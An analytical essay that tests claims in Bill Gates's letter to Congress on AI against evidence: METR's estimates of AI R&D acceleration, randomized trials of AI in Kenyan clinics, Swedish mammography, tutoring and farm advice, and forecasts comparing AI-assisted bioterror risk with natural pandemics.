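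METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at whether this is happening. METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as before, and that AI's own contribution was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the speed-up at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

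In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times as fast, to double overall progress.

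Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power). If computing power is held fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner at this pace, so she raises her estimate to about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

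Cotra calculates that if the acceleration reinforces itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But in her model, if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the current pace, and nobody knows whether it will.

Outsiders cannot check the most important part of METR's finding either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The speed-up METR could report publicly comes from an index of benchmark results, which may overstate progress on work that is hard to check. So there is good evidence that progress had not slowed by late 2026, but less evidence about how far it will go. That is fairly strong support for Gates's forecast, which gives no date.

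### The "normal technology" dispute

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI could outperform people on every test and still change society slowly. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from making useful products, and both of these from the adoption of those products. Adoption can go only as fast as people change their habits, firms reorganise and institutions write new rules. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

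Gates attacks a very similar view in his letter to Congress, without naming anyone who holds it. He calls the comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading", partly because AI spreads through devices people already have, so nobody has to wait for new equipment. This is true and explains how AI could reach so many users so quickly, but it doesn't address the point about factories, whose owners still had to reorganise after the motors arrived.

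Gates's better reply is that AI replaces thinking, which earlier tools left to people. If an AI can work out how to reorganise a company, write the new procedures and answer the staff's questions, it speeds up adoption as well as invention. How much it speeds up adoption depends on how much of the delay is time spent thinking. A hospital that worries about lawsuits or a regulator that wants two years of patient data may not move faster because the software is more capable.

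Epoch's experience supports each side in part. AI that does 65 percent of a job acceptably still needs a person to find and fix the rest, which may be why its economic effects have lagged behind its test scores. But Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test and now partly automates that step in its own work. Epoch adopted the AI quickly once it was good enough, though it is a small organisation that needed nobody's permission. If other employers behave similarly, change could look slow across the economy but come suddenly for particular tasks and the people who do them.

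So far, the least supported of the letter's four claims is that AI will change society more than any other invention. That would require AI to keep improving and institutions to adapt to it.

### How Gates's view of the pace changed

In the summer of 2025, Gates told CNN that AI was improving "at a rate that surprises me", according to *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that 'surprises'* (Coacci, 2025). He said it could not yet do the most complex programming, and that experts disagreed about whether this was a year or two away or more like ten.

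By January 2026 Gates was confident that AI would exceed human ability, but he still did not say when. Then he looked closely at Claude Code, and its skill at programming, the subject he knows best, shocked him. He told the Times that only the graphical user interface and ChatGPT had stunned him before. He now calls the AI era "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different" from earlier periods of technological change and says he is staking everything he knows on that judgement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

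Gates's expertise in programming makes him a good judge of what he saw, but programming is also among the fields where AI has advanced fastest, because computers can check so much of the work. Someone whose strength was graphic design or planning research would have had less reason to be shocked in 2026.

In December, Gates told Congress that AI will "soon" be substantially better than people at most tasks. He has not said how soon, so his forecast has not missed a deadline of the kind he complained about in January.

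## AI in clinics, schools and farming

More capable AI helps patients, pupils and farmers only if it reaches them and changes what happens in the clinic, classroom or field. Gates is confident that it will do both. In the letter, as Pringle reprints it, he writes that medical advice available at any hour "will improve medicine by every measure" and that personalised learning will be "game changing", and he has similar hopes for farming. Researchers have tested versions of all three claims, several in randomized trials, where chance decides who gets the new tool so that other differences between the groups tend to even out.

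### Diagnosis in tests

The most impressive results in medicine come from tests of diagnosis. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its system MAI-DxO had solved up to 85 percent of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that this was more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objects that the 21 physicians in the comparison, who scored 20 percent, were not allowed to use textbooks or consult colleagues, as doctors do all the time in practice.

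Microsoft's next study, published in Science in October 2026, answers part of that objection. Generalist physicians and MAI-DxO again worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, but this time the physicians had reference materials. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the AI was right in 83 percent of the very hard journal cases and the physicians in 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent. The second comparison matters more for Gates's argument, because few patients have illnesses as puzzling as those in the journal cases.

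In an earlier study in Science, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center used real patients' records to ask a model for second opinions on 76 emergency room cases, and it did better than the doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who got worse after treatment. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working, while the AI correctly pointed to a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart.

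These tests end with the diagnosis. For the patient to benefit, somebody must also notice and record the important symptoms, the clinician must believe the AI, the clinic must have the right drug, and the drug must work. The AI also adds nothing when the clinician would have been right without it.

The losses at each step compound. In a hypothetical clinic, clinicians diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly on their own, and an AI catches 24 of the 30 errors. If the clinicians act on half of these warnings, 12 patients get a better diagnosis. If nine of those 12 can get the right treatment, and it improves the outcome for a third of the nine, three of the original 100 patients are better off, even though the AI caught four-fifths of the errors.

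### The Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, which runs private clinics in Nairobi, has built an AI tool that clinicians can override, which is one of Gates's conditions for medical AI. Two large studies have measured the tool's effects.

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for one. As an officer types notes, the tool, AI Consult, sends them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model first released in 2024. A green light means the model found no problem. Yellow means there is advice that the officer may open or ignore. Red means there is a safety concern, which the officer must read before continuing but can then reject.

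It took Penda several attempts to get officers to use AI. An earlier version worked only when they clicked a button, and they used it in about 60 percent of visits. For the new version, Penda chose a faster model over slower ones that reason more deeply, because officers find it awkward to change a plan they have already explained to the patient. Penda also made the red warnings less frequent after finding that people learned to ignore them when there were too many.

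*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers who had the tool with officers who did not, across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. But when Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Almost all the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

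A randomized trial followed, and Nature Medicine published it in the summer of 2026. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues gave the tool to 52 randomly chosen clinical officers and withheld it from 51 others. Treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that did not go away, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0 percent).

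These raw figures slightly favour working without AI, but the adjusted result favours AI. Officers rather than patients were randomly assigned, which left the two groups of patients unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the tool may have had no effect. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the 23 percent decrease and explained that it was not statistically significant, but left out the raw figures.

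The trial was too small to show whether the tool prevents treatment failures, because few treatments fail. With about 100 failures in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by around 14, and a tool that prevented a fifth of failures would avoid only about 19. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial does make a large short-term benefit unlikely, since its estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

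Officers with the tool wrote better records. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds that the diagnosis was appropriate were 74 percent higher in the AI group. Since the tool prompts officers to complete their notes, some of this improvement may reflect more complete notes rather than better care. The trial found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

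The panel also examined 1,000 red warnings. It considered about 92 percent of them safe and appropriate and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate. Yet officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of these cases and partly in 57 percent, and the panel judged 72 percent of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. This complicates Gates's condition about overriding, because the same power that protects patients from the few bad warnings lets officers dismiss the many good ones. A more accurate model would not have helped much, because the advice was already mostly sound. In the first study, the tool's effect grew after Penda started encouraging officers to use it, but the randomized trial added no such encouragement.

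There is still a reasonable case for using the tool. It costs about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents, though these figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the system. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR that she thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow box from the tool prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful.

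Penda audits its clinics regularly, so AI might achieve more in clinics where care is worse. It might also achieve less, because those clinics often lack the computers, drugs and specialists needed to get good advice and act on it. Njeri's patient, for example, benefited because she had somewhere to send him.

AI's effect on clinicians' skills is also uncertain. During the first study, the share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent, so officers seem to have learned from the tool, or at least learned what to write in the notes to avoid a warning. Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on AI for years could instead erode clinicians' skills.

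### Breast screening in Sweden

AI has done better in a trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with using AI to assign each scan to one or two readers and help them find suspicious areas. The trial covered 105,915 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

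Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on a trial in which screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, often because the earlier one missed them. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* presents this as a 12 percent reduction, but a difference of 11 women could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI was no worse than two radiologists, and they succeeded.

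This task was easier than the one in Nairobi. The AI had to answer one question about one image that radiologists were going to look at anyway, and women with a suspicious scan could then get further tests and treatment. But the trial did not show that fewer women died, and some of the additional cancers detected might never have caused harm.

Gates gives a similar example from the United States in his August essay, extracts of which the newspaper Il Foglio published as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026). Nearly 2,000 US hospitals use Viz.ai, which checks scans for strokes and other emergencies and alerts the medical team. Software like this can make up for a missing specialist only if the hospital has a scanner.

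### Patients who ask AI themselves

Gates wants patients as well as clinicians to have AI, and writes that he uses it to understand his own health. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by giving 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asking what the problem might be and where to seek help. Some used one of three AI models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

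When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than the control group. These users often left out important details, and when a model offered both good and bad suggestions, they did not reliably choose the good ones.

The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The participants were also only imagining that they were ill. But the gap between 95 and 35 percent is a reason not to judge a medical chatbot by its exam results. Gates's own experience is poor evidence of how others would fare, because he understands the technology and can ask excellent doctors to check what a chatbot tells him.

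### Taking AI to African clinics

Eleven days after the letter, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, which aims to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) says the tools should help health workers follow complicated guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. The partners have committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, or $50,000 per clinic. Cullinan's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) notes that they call it a pilot.

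In May the Gates Foundation and Anthropic pledged $200 million for AI in health, education and related areas, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Gates Foundation Launch $200 Million Partnership for AI* (2026). In September the foundation promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years. According to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026), 40 percent will go to health, 40 percent to education, 10 percent to farming, and 10 percent to underlying resources such as data in languages that AI does not yet handle.

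Language is another of Gates's conditions. More than 90 percent of the data used to train early language models came from English-language sources, according to allAfrica. This hardly affected the Penda trial, because patients never used the tool themselves. It would matter much more to someone like Gaudence Ngendahayo, a Rwandan community health worker whom Gates describes in the Gates Foundation's 2026 Goalkeepers report. She visits homes and has to judge whether a child's fever is dangerous, usually without tests or a doctor nearby. An AI on her phone would have to understand how families in her district describe an illness.

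Workers like her may also have more to gain than Penda's officers. OpenAI estimates that sub-Saharan Africa lacks 5.6 million health workers, and for many patients the alternative to AI is no advice. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University, who had no part in the Penda trial, told NPR that he was most excited about AI's potential to give more people access to care. The trial did not measure whether AI increased access.

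Gates's last condition is that governments lead, because he thinks the market won't bring AI to the poorest patients. Rwanda is the clearest example so far of a government doing this. Besides hosting Horizon 1000, its government set up an AI Scaling Hub, for which the foundation pledged up to $7.5 million over three years, according to allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). Neither Penda study can show how well a government would lead this work, since Penda is a private company that operates in a large city and has its own software team.

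Gates doesn't want to wait for more evidence. In Rwanda in July, he argued that bringing AI to Africa only after it had benefited richer countries would deepen health inequality, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). The Gates Foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026) adds that decisions made in the next 12 to 18 months could determine who benefits. The history of medicines reaching Africa years late supports his argument. But the best trial so far found no clear benefit to patients, and Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon who studies AI in health care, told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continuing oversight.

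If the Horizon 1000 partners chose at random which clinics got the AI tools first, they could start at once and still find out whether patients recovered more often with them. A thousand clinics would see far more than the 139,000 patients that Mateen considers necessary.

Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, said in an interview for *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) that AI will not replace the lost aid. The health share of the new AI money is about $200 million a year. Health aid to poor countries fell by nearly $6 billion in 2025, according to IHME's latest estimate, so the AI money for health equals about 3 percent of the loss.

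### AI tutors

Gates says he saw personalised learning work at a New Jersey school, which he doesn't name. It may have been First Avenue School in Newark, where he watched classes use Khanmigo, an AI tutor made by the non-profit Khan Academy, in May 2024. *My trip to the frontier of AI education* (2024), his essay about that visit, describes how teachers and pupils used the tutor but gives no test results. A visit like this can justify a trial, but the trial is still needed to find out whether the tutor improves learning.

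*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports such a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils used Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor available. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and their small gains were similar to those the exercises bring without one.

Google's tutor did much better in Sierra Leone, where teachers led classes in using it for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil above about 60 percent of the others. Google, which was testing its own product, calls this more than a year of typical progress. The gain is smaller than that comparison suggests, because pupils in poor countries often learn little in a normal year.

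AI tutoring seems to have done harm at a US university. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) studied the classes of 30 instructors. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to the tutor than in other sections of the same course. A drop of that size would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

The three results are less contradictory than they look. A tutor can help only if pupils use it, and in Tennessee most of them rarely did. Teachers in Sierra Leone made the tutor part of the lesson, so pupils there did use it. Those pupils probably also had fewer other sources of help. American students could already use chatbots, textbooks and videos, so a new tutor had less to add.

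This does not explain why grades would fall. Students may have let the AI do work they would have learned from, or the tutor may have displaced something better, such as practice problems or conversations with the instructor. Grades are also a less reliable measure than a common test because instructors mark differently, and with only 30 instructors, a few strict ones could affect the result.

An experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students supports the first explanation. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version that offered hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but on a later exam without AI, students who had used it did 17 percent worse than those who had never had it. The version with hints raised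 practice scores even more, and students who used it did about as well on the exam as those who had practiced without AI.

By his August essay, Gates had become worried that AI, which could help people learn more than ever, might lead many to learn less. He cites a preliminary study in which people who used AI more were worse at critical thinking, especially the young. The study found an association, so people who already dislike thinking hard may turn to AI more often. The Turkish experiment is better evidence for his worry. Gates wants to preserve "productive struggle", the effort that builds understanding. He suggests that an AI should explain a new idea fully but hold back the answer when checking whether the pupil has understood.

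The second question in Gates's letter was about innovations that improve equality. On that question, the Sierra Leone trial is less encouraging than its average result suggests, because the stronger pupils gained most. An AI tutor could therefore help Sierra Leone catch up with richer countries while widening the gap between pupils in the same classroom.

AI may do more for education by helping teachers. In *The road to 2045*, the Gates Foundation says it hopes AI will save them time on marking and lesson planning. In a trial in England that the Education Endowment Foundation published in 2024, the time saved was useful but far from game changing. Science teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide cut their planning time by 31 percent, or about 25 minutes a week, with no visible loss of quality.

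The foundation is spending heavily on these hopes despite a disappointing record. Suzman concedes in *The road to 2045* that US education has made less progress over 25 years than the foundation had hoped. He then says that AI can play a transformative role and "already has", which the trials do not support. The September pledge implies about $200 million a year for AI in education. Without knowing the size of the whole budget, we can't tell from this figure whether AI is "a focus" of education spending, as in Fortune's text of the letter, or "the biggest focus", as GeekWire quoted it.

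### Advice for poor farmers

Gates promises that poor farmers will soon get better advice, on everything from weather to soil, than the richest farmers get today. He repeated this in August and added that, in low-income countries, he sees AI having its fastest effect in farming. But farming gets only about $50 million a year, a tenth of the foundation's new AI money.

Right after this promise, the letter mentions the foundation's $1.4 billion for farmers. AI forecasts and advice are only part of that much broader programme, though the placement could suggest that the money is for AI. The foundation announced it at COP30, the United Nations climate conference of November 2025, as a four-year commitment to help small farmers adapt. The Gates Foundation's *Progress is possible* lists better seeds and tools among the things the money will pay for.

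Farmers were getting advice by phone long before chatbots existed, and trials of those services suggest what to expect from AI. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) combined results from sub-Saharan Africa and India and found that digital advice raised harvests by about 4 percent and the odds that farmers used recommended products, such as fertiliser, by 22 percent. A farmer who harvests a tonne of maize would gain about 40 kilograms. Messages cost so little that this can be excellent value, but the gain is too small to transform a farmer's life.

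Some services had no measurable effect. In *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers*, Fafchamps and Minten (2012) tested a text service that offered market prices, weather forecasts and crop advice in 100 villages in Maharashtra. On average, farmers who received it did not get better crop prices or lose less to storms. Knowing the price in a distant market does little to help a farmer who cannot get there or has to sell at once to repay a loan.

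AI could improve on these services because it can answer a farmer's specific question in their own language. The foundation describes Y.S. Annapurna, who grows bananas on half an acre in Andhra Pradesh and photographs diseased leaves with her phone to find out what is wrong. Gates's comparison may soon be true for plant diseases, since an app can recognise more of them than most human advisers. Soil advice is harder because a rich farmer can pay a laboratory to analyse samples from every field, and no model can work out the chemistry of an untested field.

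Better advice may also help some farmers more than others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), by Otis and colleagues, describes an experiment that gave Kenyan small business owners an AI adviser on their phones. Owners who had been doing well improved, while those already struggling did worse. The participants were not farmers, but poor farmers too must decide which advice suits their situation and find the money to follow it.

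Weather forecasts are the strongest part of Gates's case. The start of the monsoon is the most important date of the year for millions of Indian farmers. Farmers who sow too early can lose their seed to a dry spell, and sowing late shortens the growing season. Burlig and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range forecasts as climate adaptation*, randomly divided 250 villages in Telangana into groups and gave one group a forecast of the monsoon's arrival well in advance. Farmers who learned that the rain would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who got good news spent more on their crops. The forecast was valuable because farmers believed it and received it early enough to act on it.

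That forecast did not come from an AI model, but AI has since made such forecasts much cheaper to produce. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts correctly predicted that the monsoon would stall partway across the country. In phone surveys in two states, 31 to 52 percent of farmers said they had changed their plans because of the forecasts. This was not a trial, so it cannot show how much the farmers gained, and people may tell a government caller that its message was useful even if it wasn't.

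Some of India's poorest farmers may already have had better weather forecasts than rich farmers had a few years earlier, but they still could not do as much with them. A farmer with a well and some savings can sow before the rain or switch crops, while one who has already borrowed money for seed may have to plant it whatever the forecast.

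## Is an AI-assisted biological attack a greater risk than a natural pandemic?

An AI that knows enough biology to help a clinic could also help someone spread disease. In the letter, as Pringle reprints it, Gates says a non-government group using open-source AI to "design a bioterrorism weapon" is "an even greater risk than a naturally caused pandemic". He gives no figures and doesn't explain what he means by "greater".

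Gates could mean that an attack is more likely than a natural pandemic, that it would kill more people, or that the world is less prepared for it. One of these can be true without the others. For example, an attack could be less likely than a natural pandemic but kill more people.

Likelihood and deadliness combine in a simple formula:

expected deaths per year = yearly probability × deaths if it happens

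A 1 percent yearly chance of an event that kills ten million people comes to 100,000 expected deaths a year, though in most years nobody dies. The fair comparison is between a natural pandemic and an attack that a group carries out, because a design for a biological weapon alone harms nobody.

### How often to expect another Covid

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and compared their intensity, the share of the world's population that each killed per year. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and modern treatments had changed how outbreaks end. From these intensities and the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019, they estimated that an epidemic at least as intense as Covid occurs every 59 years on average, a 1.7 percent chance per year, and one at least as intense as the 1918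 flu every 400 years.

The paper also gives a 38 percent chance of experiencing a pandemic like Covid in one's lifetime. That figure is for Covid without any efforts to stop it, which Marani and colleagues assume would have killed eight times as many people. For a pandemic as deadly as Covid actually was, a 59-year interval between such pandemics implies an 82 percent chance over a 100-year life.

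The 59 years may be too short because the calculation uses reported deaths. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) gives 7.0 million reported Covid deaths from 2020 to 2023 but 22.1 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected from earlier trends). Based on excess deaths, Covid was about twice as intense as Marani and colleagues assumed, and on their curve a pandemic that intense would occur roughly once a century.

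In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year and put the chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as Covid higher, at 2 to 3 percent. The simulations come from Ginkgo Biosecurity, which sells disease monitoring and benefits from concern about pandemics. Still, the two estimates differ by no more than a factor of three, which is close for events this rare. Both groups also expect natural outbreaks to become more frequent as people disturb more animal habitats.

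### How likely is an attack?

Estimates for attacks rely much more on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median specialist put the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most respondents didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model already could.

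This 1.5 percent includes much smaller epidemics than the roughly 2 percent for another Covid, because Covid killed about 200 times as many people as the survey's threshold. A closer comparison is Madhav and colleagues' estimate of a 6.8 percent yearly chance of a natural respiratory epidemic that kills more than 80,000 people. On that basis, a natural epidemic of roughly this size is more than four times as likely as a human-caused one, even if AI has raised the risk as much as the specialists predicted.

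The institute's next survey suggests that it has not. After o3's result became public, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and specialists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median estimate was again 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent after they learned of a trial in which AI gave beginners no measurable help with laboratory work. The two surveys questioned different people, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind about o3. But the 1.5 percent figure was a forecast about a hypothetical AI, and the surveys show that it doesn't automatically become the right estimate once a real AI passes the test.

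The respondents also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. Before seeing the trial's results, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high.

Even the low median covers more than Gates's scenario, because Parry and colleagues count laboratory accidents as human-caused and the question did not exclude attacks by governments. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament that separated governments from other attackers. Its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 0.15 attacks by governments and 0.038 by non-state groups with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050. The figure for non-state groups is about 0.14 percent a year. If Gates means that an attack by a non-state group is more likely than a natural pandemic, the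 forecasts contradict him.

### How deadly an attack would have to be

A less likely event can still be the greater risk if it kills enough people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a natural pandemic has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and kills 20 million people. That gives 400,000 expected deaths a year. An attack with a 1.5 percent yearly chance would have to kill about 27 million people on average to match that. With a 0.3 percent chance, it would have to kill about 133 million.

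The example favors Gates's argument because it gives every natural pandemic the same death toll. Some would kill far more than 20 million people. In simulations by Madhav and colleagues, events with more than 50 million deaths are 1.4 percent of all outbreaks but cause 68 percent of the deaths. The simulations average 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory epidemics, six times the figure in the example. An earlier calculation for influenza alone gave about 720,000 a year.

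| Yearly chance of an attack | Average deaths needed to match 400,000 a year | Average deaths needed to match 2.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 200 million | 1.25 billion |
| 0.3% | 133 million | 833 million |
| 1.5% | 27 million | 167 million |
| 3% | 13 million | 83 million |

The estimate of natural pandemic risk can also change. If a pandemic like Covid comes once in a century, as the excess deaths suggest, the 400,000 in the example falls to 200,000 and every number in the middle column halves. Even then, an attack with a 1.5 percent yearly chance would need to kill 13 million people on average to match the natural risk, which is more than most forecasters of such attacks assume.

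The most detailed numerical estimate of the risk of attacks is Righetti's (2025) *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It considers individuals and very small groups. Righetti multiplies the number of people who could make a dangerous virus by the share who would try and the chance that an epidemic follows, which gives an estimated 0.15 percent chance of such an epidemic each year. Multiplying this by the likely deaths gives 2,000 expected deaths. If AI could guide people capably through laboratory work and planning, and nobody took countermeasures, the chance would rise to about 1 percent and expected deaths to about 14,000. If AI also helped to discover new viruses, expected deaths would reach about 52,000.

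These totals are too low to compare directly with the 2.5 million, because each is the median of many simulations, while 2.5 million is an average. A few very deadly outcomes raise an average but barely change a median. Multiplying Righetti's central estimates of probability and deaths gives about 26,000 deaths a year for the AI coach and 130,000 with virus discovery, both still well below 400,000. In his worst scenario, only one simulation in 20 exceeds 985,000 deaths a year.

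Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and arrived at similar or slightly lower figures. They had read his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. He also leaves out larger organisations, which Gates's "non-government group" would include. But such organisations would have to add several times the risk that Righetti estimates for everyone else to close the gap.

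### Why past attacks say little

Non-state groups have killed few people with biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese doomsday cult with a trained virologist, worked on them in the 1990s but failed, and killed people with nerve gas instead. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. According to Williams, no suspected use of a biological weapon has killed 100,000 people.

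This record is reassuring, but it can't show which forecast is more accurate. If the chance of a very deadly attack had been 1.5 percent a year for the past 50 years, there would still have been a 47 percent chance of seeing none. At 0.3 percent a year, that chance would have been 86 percent.

We could learn more from failed attempts, but many never become public. Righetti found eight publicly known American cases involving one particular poison this century, or about one every three years. Some specialists told him the true number was more than ten a year. Terrorists also copy each other, so attempts come in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s.

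AI could make the past an even worse guide by changing both who is able to attack and who wants to. Someone who thinks a biological weapon would take a year to build and probably fail may not bother, but might try if an AI made success look likely. Righetti's model includes this effect, but he had to guess its size. But Williams reports that many forecasters doubted that even capable groups would choose a biological weapon, because nobody can aim an epidemic and guns and bombs are easier to use.

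### Could attacks have a heavier tail?

An AI-assisted attack is not more likely than a natural pandemic, so Gates's claim depends on a small number of extremely deadly attacks. The distribution of natural epidemics also has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In the data of Marani and colleagues, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in intensity contributes about twice as much to the expected toll as the step before.

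Attacks might have an even heavier tail than natural pandemics, because evolution doesn't select viruses for killing people, while an attacker can choose one for that purpose. The forecasts from 2022 fit this idea. Superforecasters gave a natural pathogen a 1 percent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and an engineered one 0.8 percent. But they thought an engineered pathogen was more likely to cause human extinction, at 0.01 percent compared with 0.0018 percent for a natural one. The tournament's biosecurity experts thought engineered pathogens were more than three times as likely as natural ones to kill at least a tenth of humanity, and 100 times as likely to cause extinction. But only seven of these experts answered the final survey, and the organizers had recruited some of them for their interest in such catastrophes. An engineered pathogen could also come from a government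 or a laboratory accident.

There are good reasons to expect that an epidemic started by the groups Gates has in mind would be less likely than a natural one to reach an extreme death toll. These groups may use whatever is easiest to make, and they can't reliably know in advance how well a virus will spread between people. Righetti notes that respondents to the 2025 survey thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the history of natural epidemics would suggest. That history comes from a time before most vaccines and antibiotics, which would also save lives after an attack.

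The answer depends more on how much weight the most extreme epidemics get than on almost anything else. Righetti compared several ways of estimating the average death toll of a successful attack, and most gave between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he excluded epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, the range fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

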